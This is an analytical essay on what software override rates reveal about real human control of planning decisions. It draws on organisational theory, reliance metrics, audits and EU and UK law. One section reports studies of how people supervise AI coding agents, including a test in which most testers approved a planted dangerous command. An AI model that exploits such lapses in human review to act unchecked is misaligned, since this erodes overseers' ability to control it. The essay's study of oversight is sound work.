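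Let *a* be the probability that the subordinate proposes the project the boss would have picked. The boss then overrules the subordinate with probability *E* × (1 − *a*). If the planner is the boss and the software is the subordinate, this formula gives both firms an override rate of 2 percent. Firm A has *E* = 80 percent and 1 − *a* = 2.5 percent, and Firm B has *E* = 10 percent and 1 − *a* = 20 percent.

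In the model, if the software always has a proposal ready, the boss gains from her own effort only when that proposal is wrong, so the benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − *a*. Firm A's planners gain an eighth as much from checking as Firm B's, so a full review of accurate software will probably lapse unless the company deliberately pays for it.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole list six things that increase a subordinate's real authority: overload, lenient rules, urgent decisions, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors. Overload most clearly applies to planning. The forecasters at the retailer in the 2006 study had complete formal authority over each forecast, but only about 22 seconds to use it. In the theory, real authority also encourages a subordinate to show initiative, which a boss may want. That part doesn't apply to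 software, because overruling it doesn't make it less motivated.

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they asked whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. Congress seldom punishes an agency. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983) pointed out that this could be because Congress pays no attention, or because agencies, to avoid punishment, already do what Congress wants. They examined the Federal Trade Commission, which many people thought was out of control in the 1970s, and found that its choice of cases changed with the political views of the members of Congress who oversaw it.

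In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron makes a related argument about presidents, who veto very few bills. Congress often writes bills to avoid a veto, so a president can shape even the bills he signs. Vetoes are much more common for important bills when the other party controls Congress, which is when the two sides are most likely to disagree.

Training software on past overrides, as Alibaba did with its packing instructions, can have the same effect as the threat of a veto. The two studies suggest ways to tell whether a low override rate means that the software follows people's aims or that planners neglect to check it. Following Weingast and Moran, the coffee wholesaler could check whether order proposals change when its own aims do. If it decides to hold less stock and the proposals shrink without a single override, people are still directing the software. Following Cameron, it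 could look at the cases where planners and software are most likely to disagree. Suppose one order in 15 is for a promotion. If planners override 30 percent of those and none of the rest, the overall rate is 2 percent, which is much more reassuring than 2 percent spread evenly over all orders.

### What the rate can still show

The case for the override rate is that companies usually have one for every week, product group and planner, and an analyst can often identify why these rates vary.

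If a faulty data feed made an extra 10 percent of outputs wrong at both firms for one week, Firm A's override rate would rise from 2 to 10 percent and Firm B's from 2 to 3 percent. Each one-point rise in the error rate raises the override rate by *s* × (*h* − *f*) points. A company that knows from later sales when its software was unusually bad can therefore estimate how strongly its planners responded. The estimate will overstate their usual response if a broken feed produces absurd figures that are easier to spot than ordinary mistakes, or if planners look harder because they have heard about the fault.

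Slow trends are harder to interpret. Take a firm that reviews half its outputs, of which 10 percent are wrong, and catches 80 percent of the errors it sees. Its override rate is 4 percent. Each of these changes would halve it:

| What changes | Override rate | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 60 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 2% | 30 |
| Planners open half as many outputs | 2% | 80 |
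| Planners catch half as many of the errors they see | 2% | 80 |

For forecasts, the company can calculate the software's error every month, so it can rule out some of these explanations. If the override rate halves while the software's accuracy stays the same, planners are either reviewing forecasts less, catching fewer errors or making fewer needless changes. McKinley and colleagues found that people made smaller changes as forecasts improved, so a fall in overrides is unsurprising when it tracks rising accuracy.

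An abrupt fall in the override rate has fewer possible explanations than a gradual one. If a planner's rate drops from 6 percent to nearly zero in the week she takes over a colleague's products, and the software hasn't changed, she has probably stopped opening most of the forecasts.

Weighting overrides by value also helps. Planners who change 2 percent of orders may be changing 40 percent of the spending. In that case, people must have looked at at least 40 percent of the spending, so software settled at most 60 percent of it alone. This sets a tighter limit on how much was delegated than the order count does, but it gives little weight to cheap parts that can stop an assembly line.

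### What forecast value added contributes

Because FVA uses actual sales, it can reveal needless or harmful changes, but it doesn't distinguish Firm A from Firm B. Suppose wrong forecasts miss by 50 percent on average, right ones miss by 20 percent, and a correction turns a wrong forecast into a right one. Planners at both firms correct 2 percent of forecasts and remove 30 percentage points of error from each, so both firms have an FVA of 0.6 percentage points. The remaining average error is 20.15 percent at Firm A and 25.4 percent at Firm B. A manager who looks only at FVA would miss this difference, and one who looks at the final error might blame Firm B's products for being hard to forecast.

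A planner can exercise real control and still have a negative FVA. For example, a planner might review 1,000 forecasts, ten of which contain corrupted data. She fixes all ten, cutting the error on each by 80 points, but she also adjusts 400 sound forecasts and makes each one worse by 3 points. Her FVA is (800 − 1,200) ÷ 1,000, or minus 0.4 points. If the company took away her right to override, its average error would fall, but ten badly wrong orders would go out. It would do better to end the small adjustments and let her keep correcting corrupted forecasts.

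The retailer's staff who padded forecasts to cover busy weeks also had real authority over the stock, whatever their FVA. A positive or negative FVA is evidence that somebody's judgment affected the forecast. A zero could mean that the planners agreed with the software, that they never looked at its forecasts, or that their good and bad changes cancelled out.

### How people supervise coding agents

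Software developers who use AI agents now face the planner's problem at much higher speed, and the companies that sell the agents can log every intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

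Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between two of the user's messages.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A count of refused approvals alone would miss this change and show only a loss of supervision.

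The two rising figures are weaker evidence for that explanation than they appear. They are separate averages, so the interruptions could come mostly from sessions in which people still approved each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had already got enough help. The technology news site The Decoder summarised the finding less generously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

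In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act, an override rate of 3 percent, but rejected 39 percent of its plans. The same people are evidently willing to say no, so trust in the software alone doesn't explain the low override rate for permissions.

Anthropic then measured the catch rate by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replacing one permission request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing ran without a click, so the review share was nominally 100 percent, but only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

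Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human approval unfavorably. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything they owned. Still, the artificial setting alone can't explain the fall over a session, and one would expect the same of a planner reviewing her four-hundredth order proposal.

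### Measures that separate the cases

Review share is the easiest measure to add, because most planning systems can log which records a person opened. But a planner can open a record without reviewing it. Review time gives a rough check. A planner who releases 4,000 proposals in a seven-hour day has an average of at most 6.3 seconds for each. Beyond setting such upper limits, time is a poor measure of care, because an expert may see in two seconds that an order is fine, and a proposal may stay open through lunch. A more useful measure is whether planners spend longer on orders that turn out to be difficult.

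Checking a random sample of released outputs measures how many errors got past the planners. If a second planner carefully checks 100 released outputs from each firm, she should find at most one or two wrong at Firm A and about 18 at Firm B. She must judge each one on what the company knew at the time, since a sound forecast can look wrong afterwards simply because the weather changed.

Planted errors measure control more directly. Suppose each firm hides 50 false figures at random among all its outputs. Firm A's planners should correct about 40 and Firm B's about 5. Both firms also corrected 20 real errors per 1,000 outputs. Dividing 20 by the share of planted errors caught gives an estimate of 25 real errors per 1,000 outputs at Firm A (20 ÷ 0.8) and 200 at Firm B (20 ÷ 0.1), which match the true totals in the table.

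With 50 planted errors, though, Firm B's planners might easily catch 3 or 7 instead of 5, which would change the estimate to 333 or 143. The planted errors must also resemble real mistakes. A doubled order is too easy to spot, and an error caused by missing news of a half-price offer is hard to fake. The company must intercept any planted error that the planners miss before it reaches a supplier, and planners who learn of the test may look for planted errors instead of thinking about coffee demand.

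Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests something similar for software that makes decisions about people. Its audit guide, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The guide also asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

Randomly excluding some decisions from human control shows how much people influence the result by any route. The wholesaler could choose 40 of its 400 SKUs at random and run them for three months on the software's standard settings, with no edits to forecasts, orders or safety stocks. If orders for the other 360 look much the same on average, planners were having little effect. If they differ, the gap includes the effect of changed settings, which an override count leaves out. A company can also ask a planner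 to forecast a few random products before she sees the software's figures, to find out how often she would have disagreed with them.

Drills test whether people could take over. The company switches off the planning system for one product group for a day, and planners place the orders using stock counts and recent sales. If each planner can handle 60 SKUs a day that way and the group has 400, the company knows how many people it would need in an outage and which products it would have to neglect. The ICO's guide also suggests a manual fallback. A second kind of drill measures the response to a known fault, from the first wrong order until someone stops more from being released. An eleven-day response is too slow if the supplier delivers in nine days. Neither drill shows how carefully people check orders on an ordinary day.

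### Judging when to follow the software

Withholding the system's forecast until planners have made their own allows a more exact measure of reliance than the override rate. Researchers who study AI advice usually define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a refinement that compares a person's first decision with her final one. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who was wrong at first switches to a correct recommendation. Relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who was right at first keeps her decision despite a wrong recommendation.

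Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that counts of this kind can't distinguish following the software too often from following it on the wrong occasions. They define the reliance level only over cases where the two disagree:

reliance level = probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own

An override rate can't show how much a planner relies on the AI, because it includes all the cases in which the planner would have ordered the same quantity anyway. Two yardsticks help in judging the person's results. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would get by making the best possible use of both answers and the details of the case.

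Take 100 orders on which planner and software disagree, with the software right on 60 and the planner on 40. Always following the software gets 60 right. For simplicity, say that an ideal decision-maker could get all 100 right. Anna and Ben each work through such a set:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the software | 60 times | 80 times |
| Right when following it | 40 | 60 |
| Right when overriding it | 20 | 20 |
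| Right in total | 60 | 80 |

Anna follows the software as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but she does no better than the software alone because she overrides it on the wrong orders. Ben overrides too seldom but does much better, because all his overrides are right. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into a reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and a discrimination loss, from choosing the wrong cases. They express each as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 40 orders. Anna has a discrimination loss of 100 percent and no reliance loss, while Ben has a reliance loss of 50 percent and no discrimination loss.

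Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely, but that this reduced their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

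If planners resemble those test-takers, a company that pushes its override rate up or down addresses the smaller of the two losses. It would do more good by showing planners where the software tends to fail. But the participants were volunteers in online studies, and the method only let them choose one answer or the other, whereas a planner can settle on a figure in between.

### Override records as legal evidence

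Ordinary stock orders fall outside the laws on human oversight of AI, which protect people's safety and rights. But companies use related software to schedule staff, set pay and remove drivers from delivery platforms, and they can lose money if no person really made those decisions.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. It doesn't set an override rate or require a record of overrides.

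Article 12 of the EU AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Its third paragraph requires the log to identify the people who verified a result, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12*). *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are inadequate because serious failures often come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty to make users aware of over-reliance is hard to enforce and falls mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on how the customer organises the work.

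These rules don't yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that might define adequate oversight are still unfinished.

British law comes closer to using override records. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new rules took effect in February 2026 for significant decisions about people that software makes alone. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system and consider the relevant facts. The organisation should also record how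 the person was involved. The guidance was still a draft in November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the final version as forthcoming.

The ICO applies these criteria to each decision, and it rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions receive no human involvement. This is stricter than the statistical idea of control. Firm C reviews a well-chosen 20 percent of its decisions and misses very little, but the ICO would treat the other 80 percent as made by software alone. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and software applies it, the ICO treats the decision as the person's, but designing or building a system that evaluates people doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions.

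An override rate alone wouldn't settle whether a decision was solely automated. In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated. Both conditions matter, since even a careful reviewer will agree with excellent software nearly every time.

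The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a recruitment case study in which software rates applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single override rate for the whole process would hide this difference in scrutiny, while separate rates for each colour would at least give reason to check whether the manager was reviewing the red scores properly.

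In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for having software deactivate drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis, an EU rule against significant decisions that software makes alone. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

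In a dispute like that one, a log of reversed decisions would show that somebody had the authority to intervene and used it. The log would be less useful in the case of a driver whose deactivation stood, because the company would need to show that a person had considered his case and agreed. A company that records reasons only for overrides has no such evidence for the decisions it upheld, which are the most likely to end up in court.

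### When the rate becomes a target

Once a company or regulator rewards a particular override rate, planners can reach it without improving anything. If Firm A's managers want fewer overrides, the easiest way to halve the rate is to review half as many outputs, which raises missed errors from 5 to 15 per 1,000. Planners could also move their changes into safety stocks, which would lower the rate without reducing their influence.

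A firm can just as easily satisfy pressure to override more. If an auditor told Firm B that a 2 percent override rate looked like rubber-stamping and 5 percent would be acceptable, its planners could alter 30 correct outputs in every 1,000 to reach that rate. The firm would still miss 180 errors, and it would add 30 new ones if the changes were careless. The ICO's concern about reviewers who routinely agree could similarly lead a nervous hiring manager to reverse one rejection in twenty to be safe.

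Other measures are harder to manipulate, though none is immune. Planners can raise their review time by leaving records open. They can't easily change the number of wrong orders an outside checker finds in a random sample, except by making fewer mistakes or influencing the checker. A sensible company would therefore tie any rewards to missed errors and use the override rate as a prompt to investigate.

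### Adding up an economy

Summing companies' override counts wouldn't show a government what share of a country's supply decisions software now makes. Suppose a supermarket chain makes 10 million daily forecasts and changes 5 percent, while a manufacturer makes 10,000 monthly forecasts and changes 70 percent. The combined rate is 5.06 percent. If the manufacturer's planners never changed a forecast again, it would fall only to 5.00 percent. A switch by the chain from daily to weekly forecasts would change the combined rate far more.

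Data from AI providers has the same problem. Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions by agents using its models and estimated that 73 percent had a person involved in some way. It warns that the sample covers only its own customers and gives more weight to jobs with many small steps, and that it can't observe any later review inside the customer's business. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions, so the estimate describes programming much better than warehouse work.

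Weighting by money avoids some of this but counts the same goods more than once. If a wholesaler pays £3 for a jar of coffee and a supermarket then pays the wholesaler £3.80, total purchases come to £6.80 for one jar. National accounts avoid this by counting only the value each firm adds, and a delegation survey could weight its answers in the same way. Each firm would report the share of its purchasing that software released without anyone opening the proposal, which is a clearer description than "touchless" or "autonomous". Measuring change would require following the same firms and the same kinds of decision from year to year, as a price index follows the same goods. Otherwise, a boom in tiny automatic orders would look like people handing large orders over to software.

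Even a well-made total of missed errors would not show whether they happen at the same time. Suppose fifty wholesalers each place badly wrong orders in one week a year. The annual total is the same whether or not those weeks coincide. If the wholesalers use different software, roughly one of them is in trouble in any given week, and suppliers can cope. If all fifty use the same forecasting model and it fails at Easter, they all order badly in the same week.
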